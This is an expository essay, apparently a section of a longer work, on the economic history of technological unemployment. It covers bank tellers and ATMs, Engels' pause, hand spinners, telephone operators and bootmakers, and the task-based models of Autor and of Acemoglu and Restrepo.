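Mokyr and colleagues point out that such worries often appear when growth is flagging. Unusually high unemployment usually falls, whatever caused it, so someone who predicts permanent mass unemployment during a slump will probably be wrong, even if machines are doing some harm. The alarms of the 1930s, 1960s and 1970s all came from mistaking a shortage of spending for a shortage of work. Their failure is better evidence of that mistake than of what machines can do, and three alarms, all overlapping with slumps, are a small sample.

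### How economists used the record in 2015

In the summer of 2015, while American workers were still recovering from the recession of 2007–2009, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published two papers that used the historical record to respond to new fears that technology would cause mass unemployment.

Autor argued that people notice the tasks that machines take and overlook the remaining ones, which usually become more valuable. He illustrated this with the O-ring model, in which one bad step ruins the product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time, all ten go right only 35 percent of the time. If machines take over nine steps and get each right 99 percent of the time, while a worker still gets the last one right 90 percent of the time, the product comes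 out well 82 percent of the time. If the worker then improves from 90 to 99 percent, the product's success rate rises by 8.2 percentage points, more than twice the 3.5 points that the same improvement would have added before the machines arrived.

The argument holds only if at least one step still requires a person. Even then, as Autor explained, higher pay isn't guaranteed, because if many people can do the remaining step, they will compete for the work and hold wages down.

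Autor thought people would keep doing many tasks for a long time, because engineers can't easily program skills that people have but can't explain. His 2014 examples included writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis, both of which language models now do.

Mokyr and colleagues argued that the machines of the early nineteenth century could replace only a limited range of human activities. The machines also created demand for mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the factories and accountants to manage the firms. Technology produced new goods as well, and with them jobs that no economist of the time foresaw, so that a handloom weaver's child could become a telegraph operator. Mokyr and colleagues concluded that permanent mass unemployment was highly unlikely, though they thought some workers might need the government to supplement their wages.

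Earlier predictions of mass unemployment may have failed because machines of the time couldn't read, compute, compare or reason. Mokyr and colleagues wrote that future machines would do these things, at least in certain contexts, and called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. If that is why the earlier predictions failed, their failure offers less reassurance about machines that can do much more.

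Economists then fell back on comparative advantage, the principle that more gets produced when each worker or machine does the job at which it is relatively best. Imagine a robot that can pack 100 boxes or write 10 reports in an hour, and a person who can pack 50 boxes or write 1 report. The robot is better at both. But it could write 10 reports in each hour it spends packing, so if robots are scarce, it makes sense to have the person pack.

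The principle implies that the person can still find work, but not that the work will pay a decent wage. If robots become plentiful and cost £1 an hour to run, packing 100 boxes costs £1, so nobody will pay more than 50p for an hour of the person's packing. As with Wicksell's mechanism, people may stay in work only by accepting less pay.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The bank teller is the favourite example in these debates. President Barack Obama had cited cash machines as a reason businesses needed fewer workers, and Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) used Bessen's figures in response. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, but the number of tellers also rose slightly over the three decades to 2010.

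Bessen gave two reasons. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling services and getting to know customers. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. For a city that started with 100 branches, this means:

| | 1988 | 2004, if branches had not increased | 2004, with 43% more branches |
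|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 100 | 100 | 143 |
| Tellers per branch | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Tellers | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,859 |

The new branches replaced about 560 of the 700 lost teller jobs, which still left 7 percent fewer tellers than before. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to replace all the lost jobs, so the rise in the national number of tellers must have come from other years or other places.

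Cash machines did not cause all of the new bank branches. Autor notes that deregulation had also allowed banks to open more of them. Measuring the machines' effect on teller jobs would require knowing how many tellers banks would have employed with deregulation but no cash machines, which nobody knows.

The bank teller example stopped being true around the time it became famous. CareerPlanner's copy of the official figures lists 502,700 tellers in 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, counted 339,200 in 2025, about a third fewer, and projects a further 13 percent drop by 2035.

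Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the loss of teller jobs to mobile banking. Cash machines took over part of tellers' work, but banks still needed branches. Phones remove most reasons to visit one, and the number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2009. By his figures, the number of full-time tellers halved between 2010 and 2022. The timing fits his explanation, but his title oversimplifies, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects better cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch.

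People still tell this story. Oks quotes J. D. Vance, the American vice president, as saying that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was created, and calls this wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on the starting year. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, fewer than in 2025. But there were about 500,000 in 1980, more than in 2025, so Vance is plainly wrong if we count from then.

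For about thirty years, demand for bank branches grew fast enough to offset the teller jobs that ATMs replaced. Growth in demand then became too slow to do so, and teller jobs fell. This weakens the use of tellers as evidence that automation spares the workers it seems to threaten, but it is consistent with the long-run employment claim, which allows any occupation to shrink.

### What else kept people in work

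Working hours also fell between 1900 and 2000, which spread the work over more people. By the Commission's figures, the average American worked 2,662 hours in 1909 and 1,999 in 1964. At the hours of 1909, about 53 million people could have done the work that 70 million did in 1964. This doesn't mean that shorter hours created 17 million jobs, since people working longer hours would have earned and spent more. But because hours fell, steady employment doesn't show that demand for labour was steady. Keynes's forecast looked reasonable in 1930 partly because the working week in American factories had dropped from 59.6 to 50.6 hours in thirty years. Had it kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 25 hours in 2015, but it was about 41.

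Schooling helped the children of farmers move into offices. The share of young Americans finishing high school rose from about 9 percent in 1910 to about half in 1940. The Commission thought that, among farm people who left the land after the war, those who "left by the door marked 'education'" did well, while many of the rest went from rural poverty to urban poverty.

Longer schooling and pensions also took people aged 16 and over out of the labour force, which makes the unemployment rate look better but lowers the employment rate. Some of this withdrawal came before public pensions. Participation among American men aged 65 to 69 fell from 87.3 percent in 1880 to 78.8 percent in 1920, fifteen years before Congress passed the Social Security Act. The employment rate rose anyway, which strengthens the historical evidence against predictions of mass unemployment, although the rise depended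 on millions of women moving from unpaid to paid work.

Emigration also removed some jobless workers from Britain's nineteenth-century record. Mokyr and colleagues note that after 1840, people who lost their livelihoods could increasingly emigrate to North America.

Governments' management of demand probably had the most influence on when unemployment rose or fell. Productivity grew in both the 1930s and the 1960s, but unemployment rose in the 1930s, when governments let demand collapse, and fell in the 1960s, when they raised it. The main counterexample is Victorian Britain, where a fast-growing population found work without any policy of managing demand.

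Technology made many of these things possible, so it would be wrong to subtract them all and credit technology only with whatever is left. A country that needs 41 percent of its workers to grow food can't easily keep its teenagers in school or let its old people retire. Unions, voters and governments strongly influenced whether people received the gains from machines as wages, free time, schooling or unemployment.

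## What happened to displaced workers in earlier transitions?

National employment totals show whether enough jobs appeared after machines spread, but not who got those jobs or what they paid. Economic historians have learned some of this by reconstructing past wages and tracing individuals from one census to the next.

### Engels' pause

From about 1790 to 1840, output per head grew in Britain while working-class wages barely moved. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) compares output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living.

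| | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

The average real wage did not grow between 1800 and 1830, as the famous inventions came into wide use, so someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average pay began to improve. Over roughly the same period, the return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year to 15 percent, and passed 20 percent by the middle of the century. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half, and did not recover until 1900.

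Allen thinks the inventions made capital scarce. A worker with a better method does the work of several, so the inventions in effect added workers to the economy. These "effective" workers needed factories and equipment, and the people whom industry drew into towns needed houses and roads. Firms could not easily use extra labour in place of the missing capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can make that swap, at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, if capital per effective worker falls by 1 percent, the return on capital rises by about 5 percent relative to the wage of an effective worker. The owners earn 5 percent more on 1 percent less capital, so their income rises by about 4 percent relative to that of the workers.

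The high profits eventually ended the pause. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. As income shifted towards profits, investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to use the new methods, and wages began to rise with output.

Allen tested this account by simulating the British economy. He gave his model the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. The pause in wage growth disappeared when he removed population growth from the model, because there were fewer new people to equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose quickly, so population growth alone can't explain the pause. Other historians blame the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846.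 Allen regards these as incidental because his model works without them, though that doesn't prove they had no effect.

The data are also disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark built a new price index and concluded that real wages had grown faster than output, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen replies that real wages pause even with Clark's index, though less markedly. He adds that Clark underestimated output growth by using rents for newly let property, which exceed average rents when prices are rising, as they were around 1801.

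Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output but denies that labour's share of income fell much. Both can be true if the things workers buy become more expensive relative to the things they make. For example, if a weaver's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, the weaver can buy no more bread, but the same pay is now worth twice as much cloth to the employer. Crafts therefore thinks economists must look elsewhere for an example of labour-saving machines badly reducing labour's share.

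The slow growth of real wages is better established than the shift of income to capitalists. It is evidence against the claim that wages rise for most workers, at least over a working lifetime, but not evidence about jobs, because Allen ignored changes in the share of people in work.

### The hand spinners

Average wages also leave out people who lost their work altogether. Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand. Nearly all were women, who often fitted spinning around farm work. Machines raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold by 1830. Less than 1 percent of the population held the new factory jobs in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. More than 7 percent of the population would have had to find other work.

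Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider compared written descriptions of local work. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770, and in 1834 parishes answered a government inquiry into poor relief. In the places that both sources cover:

| | Around 1770 | 1834 |
|---|---|---|
| Places with hand spinning | More than 40% | None |
| Places with little or irregular work for women | One place | Half |

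Of the 1,563 parishes that answered in 1834, 14 percent had no work for women and 34 percent had little or irregular work.

These descriptions cover places rather than people, so they don't show how many spinners stayed unemployed. Farming was also in difficulty after the Napoleonic Wars, which would have reduced women's work even without spinning machines. But a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning even though the inquiry had not asked about it, which makes it hard to blame farming alone.

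Schneider adds that British women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. If machines were the main reason, this is the strongest historical evidence against the long-run employment claim, because the recovery took two centuries. Part of the twentieth-century rise in British women's employment would then have only reversed earlier losses. But Schneider says only that the loss of spinning was likely an important reason. Other scholars think that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, and records of women's work before 1800 are thin. Spinning was also an extreme case because it employed so many people and its machines improved so quickly.

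### The telephone operators

The best evidence on what happens to displaced workers comes from the American telephone industry. In 1920, operators connected most local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2 percent of American working women did this job, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches, which callers controlled by turning a dial.

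Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate the effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross studied about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Cities of this size usually switched their whole system at once, and the switch took only a few minutes.

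The comparison would mislead if AT&T had chosen cities where other jobs were plentiful. But a city's size was by far the best predictor of when it switched, because connecting calls by hand becomes much harder as a network grows. Young women's employment had also followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the change.

To learn what became of the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in censuses ten years apart. This is usually difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used a genealogy website where people had attached census records to their ancestors. They traced about 27,000 operators and compared them with working women of similar age and background who had lived in the same neighbourhoods.

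They also studied the next generation by comparing women aged 16 to 25 in successive censuses. These women were white and born in the United States, as nearly all operators were.

| Effect of the switch to dial | Women already working as operators, ten years later | Young women in later censuses |
|---|---|---|
| Working as an operator | 8 percentage points less likely | Number of operators fell by 50–80% |
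| Having any job | 4 points less likely, or about 7 points for those over 25 | No measurable change |
| Typical pay in the occupations of those with jobs | About 5% lower | About 1% lower |

The loss of 8 percentage points represents about a third of the operators who would otherwise have stayed in the job. Operators often left anyway, with turnover of up to 40 percent a year, which limited the loss. Those who would have made a career of the job suffered most. A government survey of 78 displaced operators, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, found that 51 were working a year later, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

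The next generation mostly found other work. The youngest women more often became waitresses, and those in their early twenties more often became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that businesses found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. They found no clear sign that wages had fallen to make this possible. But the lost jobs seem to have been harder to replace in cities that depended on manufacturing and had weak demand during the Depression.

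The finding that employment did not fall is somewhat uncertain. In a town with 1,000 young women, about 400 had jobs, and the switch to dial telephones eliminated about 7 operators' jobs. The best estimate is that the number of young women working did not change, but the margin of error is about 8 either way, so the employment data can't firmly rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth of secretarial and restaurant work in the same cities is better evidence that most were replaced.

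Even so, the study shows that the same machine can affect two generations very differently. Seventeen-year-olds who would have become operators could learn to type instead, but 30-year-old operators had skills that hardly anyone outside the telephone company wanted, and some moved away to find work.

### Bootmakers and shoemakers

The older workers fared better in Victorian bootmaking. In 1851, about 220,000 people in England made boots, roughly one worker in thirty. Later that decade, manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers who used it could produce more than four times as much. The trade still employed about 213,000 people in 1911, according to Platypus Economics' *What Victorian Bootmakers Can Teach*. England's population roughly doubled in those sixty years, so the trade's share of all jobs roughly halved.

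In her doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond 2024), Hillary Vipond used software to sort the job descriptions in British census records by task. She found that English bootmaking lost 152,000 artisan jobs and gained 144,000 new ones, so the total changed little. Artisan jobs declined in every county, but the new jobs were mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire.

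Vipond then linked individuals from one census to the next and found that bootmakers already in the trade, particularly men, rarely lost their jobs. Instead, fewer young men entered the trade. Mechanisation took decades, and some customers kept buying handmade boots, so the older men could still make a living from the remaining demand. The telephone operators did not have this protection because their work ended within minutes.

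This is the most encouraging case, but the British census did not record pay. A bootmaker who kept his trade may have earned less each year as factory boots became cheaper, and the linked records would not show it.

In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cockriel studied American shoemakers after the arrival of the McKay stitcher, a machine that sewed soles to uppers. The shoemakers most exposed to the machine left their trade for lower-paid work and did not move elsewhere. Cockriel estimates that they lost the equivalent of 2.2 years' wages over a lifetime, and that their children, who could no longer follow them into a skilled trade, lost 2.5 years' wages. These estimates depend on a model of how people choose occupations, because the census did not record earnings then.

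Age also affected where workers went in other American trades. Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) used linked census records to study the decline of middle-skilled manufacturing work. Older workers were more likely to move into unskilled physical labour, while younger workers led the moves into growing occupations.

### Why the employment rate can recover when the workers don't

These cases are evidence against the claim that displaced workers find comparable work themselves. The bootmakers are a partial exception, but mainly because few of them were displaced. The cases are much weaker evidence against the claim about long-run employment, because new generations can restore the employment rate.

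Suppose 100 operators in a town lose their jobs at 40 and never work again, while every school-leaver who would have joined them becomes a typist. The employment rate falls at first. After 25 years the operators would have retired anyway, and the rate is the same as if the machine had never been introduced. An economist who looked only at the start and end of the period would see full recovery, even though the 100 operators had lost 2,500 years of work between them.

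The telephone study fits this pattern, but it compares cities with each other, so it can't show the effect on the whole country. Operators were also a small share of the workforce, and they lost their jobs one city at a time while demand for office workers was growing. A machine that displaced a tenth of all workers at once would be a harder test of whether employment recovers. The closest example is hand spinning, the one case in which employment may not have recovered for generations.

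### When economists took notice

Economists had long accepted that machines hurt some workers, but had rarely measured how badly or for how long. Vipond (2020) wrote that nobody had quantified how many workers lost their jobs to machines during the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr and colleagues doubted in 2015 that the number was large, while the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argued in 2019 that the short-term harm was devastating.

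The evidence gradually became central between the late 2010s and the mid-2020s. Studies of modern workers hurt by imports had already drawn attention to people who don't recover, and digitised census records let economists look for such people in the past. In *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), Conversable Economist compared Britain's stagnant wages with those of the present-day United States. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal, published the telephone study in 2024. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues cited the American shoemakers in *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026), an article about industrial robots.

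The historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) wrote in *The Past and Future of Work* that most economists and technologists had limited knowledge of how earlier technologies had affected workers. Schneider observes that hand spinners hardly appear in economists' accounts of technology and work, partly because spinning left few statistics and partly because scholars have underestimated women's paid work.

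## Why did economists start counting tasks instead of jobs?

Spinning machines and dial telephones eliminated whole jobs, but office computers more often took over part of a job. For example, a secretary no longer had to retype letters but still ran the manager's diary. A count of secretaries would miss most of that change. Economists began to count the tasks that make up a job, though their original aim was to explain why the pay of American college graduates had pulled so far ahead of everyone else's since about 1980.

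### What skill bias couldn't explain

Economists first turned to skill-biased technological change, the idea that new technology raises demand for educated workers more than for others. Their evidence was a strong correlation between adopting computers and employing more college graduates, which held across industries, firms and factories. The standard model divides workers into skilled and unskilled, and a new technology makes one group or both more productive at everything they do.

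Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo point out in *Tasks at work* (2025) that in this model, a technology that helps skilled workers always raises the real wages of low-skilled workers, even as it widens the pay gap. Suppose a better oven lets a restaurant's chef cook twice as many meals. The restaurant needs more waiters to carry them, so waiters' pay goes up, though perhaps by less than the chef's. But skill bias alone can't explain why the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell over several decades, or why fewer of them had jobs.

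The timing of changes in wage inequality also didn't fit the skill-bias explanation. Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, noted that American wage inequality stabilised in the 1990s while computers kept improving. Skill bias couldn't explain why the pay gap between men and women narrowed, why the gap between racial groups stayed about the same, or why the rewards of education rose so much more for young workers than for older ones.

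The explanation also requires more productivity growth than the economy had. Skilled workers would have had to become about 11 percent more productive every year to account for the rise in graduates' relative pay between 1963 and 1987. Even if unskilled workers had become no more productive, that would have raised the whole economy's productivity by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it grew by 1.2 percent.

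### Routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) raised the more basic objection that calling technology skill-biased names the correlation without explaining what computers do that makes firms want more educated workers.

Economists called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Jacquard's loom of 1801 already worked this way, weaving patterns from instructions on punched cards. Adding up a payroll is routine, and so is moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were nonroutine in 2003, because nobody could write down the rules for them. A task can be repetitive and still be nonroutine. Cleaning hotel rooms is one example, because every guest leaves a different mess.

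In their model, a computer is a perfect substitute for a person on routine tasks, so nobody will pay a person more for routine work than a computer would cost. If that cost halves, pay for routine work halves too, and workers who can do nonroutine work move to it. Nonroutine work becomes more valuable because it uses the results of routine work, which are now cheaper. For example, a lawyer gives better advice when searching past cases is cheap.

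To test this, Autor, Levy and Murnane needed to know what people did at work. The US Department of Labor had sent examiners into workplaces to score more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics, such as finger dexterity and how closely the work had to keep to set standards. They matched these scores to census data and ranked the jobs of 1960 from 0 to 100 on each kind of task, so that the average worker in 1960 scored 50. They then tracked how that average moved as people changed occupations.

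| Kind of task | Change in the average rank, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|
| Routine, mental (such as bookkeeping) | −8.7 |
| Routine, manual (such as repetitive assembly) | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine, analytic (such as mathematical reasoning) | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine, interactive (such as managing people) | +11.5 |

Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, and the later declines were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. That is better evidence of computers' effect than the totals, which could have moved for many reasons. The shift also occurred among workers at every level of education, so it wasn't just a result of more people going to college. Nonroutine manual work, such as driving a lorry, fits the pattern less well, because it shrank in every decade, and fastest in the 1960s.

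The theory also implies that industries with more routine work bought more computers, and they did. An industry whose routine share of work was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 had, on average, a share of workers using computers about 13 points higher in 1997. But routine work accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use across industries.

They estimate that the shift in tasks explains 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which counting jobs would have missed. The estimate depends on scores that have no natural unit, so a job with twice the score for finger dexterity may not require twice as much of it. The examiners had also covered service jobs thinly.

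### The shrinking middle

Routine tasks are most common in jobs near the middle of the pay scale, such as office and factory work. Higher-paid managers and professionals solve problems and persuade people, while lower-paid cleaners, cooks and care workers adapt to each situation. If computers take over routine tasks, employment should therefore shrink in the middle relative to both ends. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning named this pattern job polarisation in 2003.

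Autor reports that four middle-skill groups (sales, office work, production and machine operation) accounted for 60 percent of American employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-wage occupations lost share in all 16 European Union countries he examined, and low-wage occupations gained share in 14 of them.

The number of Americans in the middle-skill groups still grew in almost every decade up to 2007. As with bank tellers, job counts therefore did not reveal these groups' falling share of employment until the recession that began that year.

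Pay didn't have to follow the same pattern. A lawyer or doctor needs five to ten years of higher education, so when demand for them rises, new competitors arrive slowly and pay goes up. Most people can learn to serve food or guard a building, so growth in jobs at the bottom need not raise pay there.

Some economists think changes in what people buy explain much of the shrinking middle of the job market. As households get richer and older, they spend more of their money on services and less on manufactured goods, so manufacturing's share of jobs falls even if no machine replaces anyone. Bárány and Siegel (2018), in *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, dated the polarisation of American jobs to the 1950s, well before office computers, and linked it to the move from manufacturing to services. Other evidence supports the computer explanation. Autor, Levy and Murnane found strong growth of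 nonroutine work inside industries, which a shift in spending between industries would not produce. Autor also reports that the share of service occupations was flat from 1959 to 1979 and grew only after that. Both explanations are probably partly right, so machines probably don't account for the whole fall from 60 to 46 percent.

### Adding new tasks

Most of this research assumed a fixed list of tasks, so people would have to crowd into fewer of them as machines took over the rest. Yet people now do many kinds of work that nobody did a century ago. In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a model in which technology both automates old tasks and creates new ones.

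In the model, making the economy's output requires a range of tasks numbered from N − 1 to N. Higher numbers are newer tasks, at which people have a greater advantage over machines. Machines do every task below some point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, the economy spends an equal share of its income on each task, so the labour share is just the fraction of tasks that people do:

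labour share = N − I

The wage bill, meaning everything employers pay in wages, is this share multiplied by output.

Automation raises I. New tasks raise N, and because the range always has length 1, each new task pushes the oldest one, which a machine was doing, off the bottom of the list. Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.40. The labour share is then 0.60, so an economy that produces £1,000 a day pays £600 in wages. Then machines take over another 0.05 of the tasks, and firms create new tasks that raise N by 0.03.

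| | Tasks that people do | Labour share | Output needed to pay £600 in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.60 | £1,000 |
| Automation only | 0.45 to 1.00 | 0.55 | £1,091 |
| Automation and new tasks | 0.45 to 1.03 | 0.58 | £1,034 |

Three effects determine the wage bill. The displacement effect is the fall in labour demand when machines take over tasks that people did, here 0.05 out of 0.60, or about 8 percent. The reinstatement effect is the rise in labour demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, here 0.03 out of 0.60, or 5 percent. The productivity effect is the rise in labour demand from producing more. In this example, output has to rise by about 3.4 percent to keep the wage bill unchanged, or by 9.1 percent if no new tasks appear.

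Whether output rises that much depends on how good the new machines are. If they do their 0.05 of the tasks for 30 percent less than people cost, total costs fall only a little and output rises by less than 2 percent. The wage bill then falls to about £590, even with the new tasks. If the machines cost 90 percent less than people, output rises by roughly 12 percent, and the wage bill rises to about £617 without any new tasks. So workers have more to fear from machines that are barely better than they are, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, than from much better machines that take over the same tasks.

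The model also distinguishes technology that makes workers better at an existing task from technology that creates new tasks, though people often say that both "augment" workers. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker faster only at drilling. If customers don't want many more holes, the worker's wage can fall, just as weavers lost work when demand for cloth was inelastic. New tasks always raise wages and the labour share in the model.

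### A race instead of a law

The older theory listed compensation mechanisms, and the historical record made economists confident that these had been enough. In the task model, a labour share that stays level for decades means instead that automation and the creation of new tasks have advanced at about the same speed, and nothing guarantees that they will keep doing so. If automation catches up with the newest tasks (I = N), the labour share is zero, however much the economy produces.

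Acemoglu and Restrepo's model includes a force that can bring automation and the creation of new tasks back into balance. When automation lowers wages relative to the cost of machines, firms have less reason to automate and more reason to find new uses for people. The labour share can then recover after a burst of automation and stabilise. But if machines are too cheap relative to people, the economy ends up automating everything. An economist who accepts the model therefore needs evidence about wages, machine costs and new tasks to justify expecting a recovery.

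Losing the race also doesn't have to mean mass unemployment. In the simplest version of the model, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one, as Wicksell expected, so the model casts more doubt on the claim about wages than on the claim about long-run employment. It predicts lower employment only if some people stop working when wages fall, or if something stops wages from falling.

### Which side was winning?

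In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used American industry data since 1947 to estimate how quickly automation displaced workers from tasks and how quickly new tasks reinstated them. When an industry's labour share changed by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain, they counted the difference as displacement if the share fell and as reinstatement if it rose.

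| Effect on labour demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Balance | −0.01% | −0.35% |

The two effects almost exactly cancelled out for forty years, but over the next thirty a shortfall built up that came to about 10 percent of labour demand. Productivity also grew more slowly after 1987, so it did less to offset the larger loss.

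Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe tasks directly, however. They inferred them from the unexplained part of changes in the labour share, which can also fall when firms gain the power to charge more above their costs or move the most labour-intensive stages of production abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo also had to assume that over any five years an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. When an industry does both, the two effects partly cancel, so the table probably understates each.

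Acemoglu and colleagues later studied how automation affected different groups of workers. They divided Americans into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and compared how the groups' wages and hours changed between 1980 and 2016. In a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and hours of work per person fell by 8.2 percent. A group that gained 10 percent in new tasks had 8.5 percent higher relative wages and worked 26 percent more hours. Automation and new tasks together explain 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. Measures of ordinary skill-biased technology explain a few percentage points at most, and firms' power over prices also seems to have mattered less.

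These are comparisons between groups, so they leave out any effect automation had on everyone's pay by making the economy more productive. A group's pay can fall 12 percent relative to others' and still be higher than before if productivity raised everyone's pay by more than that.

### Counting new kinds of work

New tasks were the weakest part of the evidence, because economists had mostly inferred them. Autor, Chin and colleagues looked for them in job titles in *New Frontiers* (2024). Americans describe their work to the census in their own words. Orville and Wilbur Wright both wrote "Merchant, bicycle" in 1900 and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 job titles, which its clerks use to sort people into a few hundred occupations. When clerks keep finding a title that matches nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common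 enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index for 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" for 2000 and "Technician, wind turbine" for 2010.

Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before, using software and then extensive manual checks to remove reworded titles. They didn't count "Software applications developer", for example, because "Software developer" was already listed. They concluded that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that were not in the 1940 index. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

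The often-cited 60 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that workers are spread evenly over the titles in their occupation. If an occupation has a million workers and 200 titles, 80 of them new, they count 400,000 of the workers as doing new work, though most may hold a few of the old titles. They checked the assumption against the full 1940 census, where the handwritten answers are public. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but less than proportionally.

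A later paper by the same team avoided the assumption by using people's own descriptions of their jobs on survey forms. According to *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the MIT centre where some of the team work, 18 percent of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The two figures have different starting dates, so they don't contradict each other. But either job titles introduced from the 1940s to the 1960s still account for a huge number of jobs, or the earlier method counted too many people.

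A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, long after people began recommending wine in restaurants. The clerks were recording that the speciality had become common. Because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles, the index can't show how much work has disappeared.

The index shows fairly clearly that new work shifted to different occupations. From 1940 to 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but after 1980 it was mainly in well-paid professions and, secondarily, in low-paid services. For college graduates, new professional work fully replaced the new middle-paid work that was lost. For people without a degree, most of the replacement was in personal and health services that paid less. The middle therefore shrank partly because machines took over old tasks there and partly because new ones stopped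 appearing.

Autor and colleagues then used patents to study which technologies create work. They compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of the tasks workers do in each occupation and of what the occupation produces. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks, as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing did for mail handlers. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails did for nail technicians. Some patents counted as both.

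Augmentation patents led to new job titles and more employment, while automation patents led to less employment and no new titles. The table shows the change in an occupation's employment per decade for every 10 percent more patents of each kind.

| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Automation | −0.03% | −0.20% |

This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding from completely different data, which makes both more credible. But the table reports correlations, so to estimate causal effects, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from twenty years earlier to predict later ones. Those estimates point the same way in both periods, but their margins of error are too wide to establish that anything changed around 1980. Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to settle whether automation has sped up.

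The Stone Center reports that people in new kinds of jobs earn more than similar people in older ones, and that the advantage is four times larger when the job is connected with new technology. This advantage shrinks as more people learn the skills. Workers under 30 and those with more education are the most likely to get these jobs, and workers aged 55 to 64 the least likely. Reinstatement can therefore restore the demand for labour without helping the people machines displaced, much as typing jobs went to school-leavers rather than former telephone operators.

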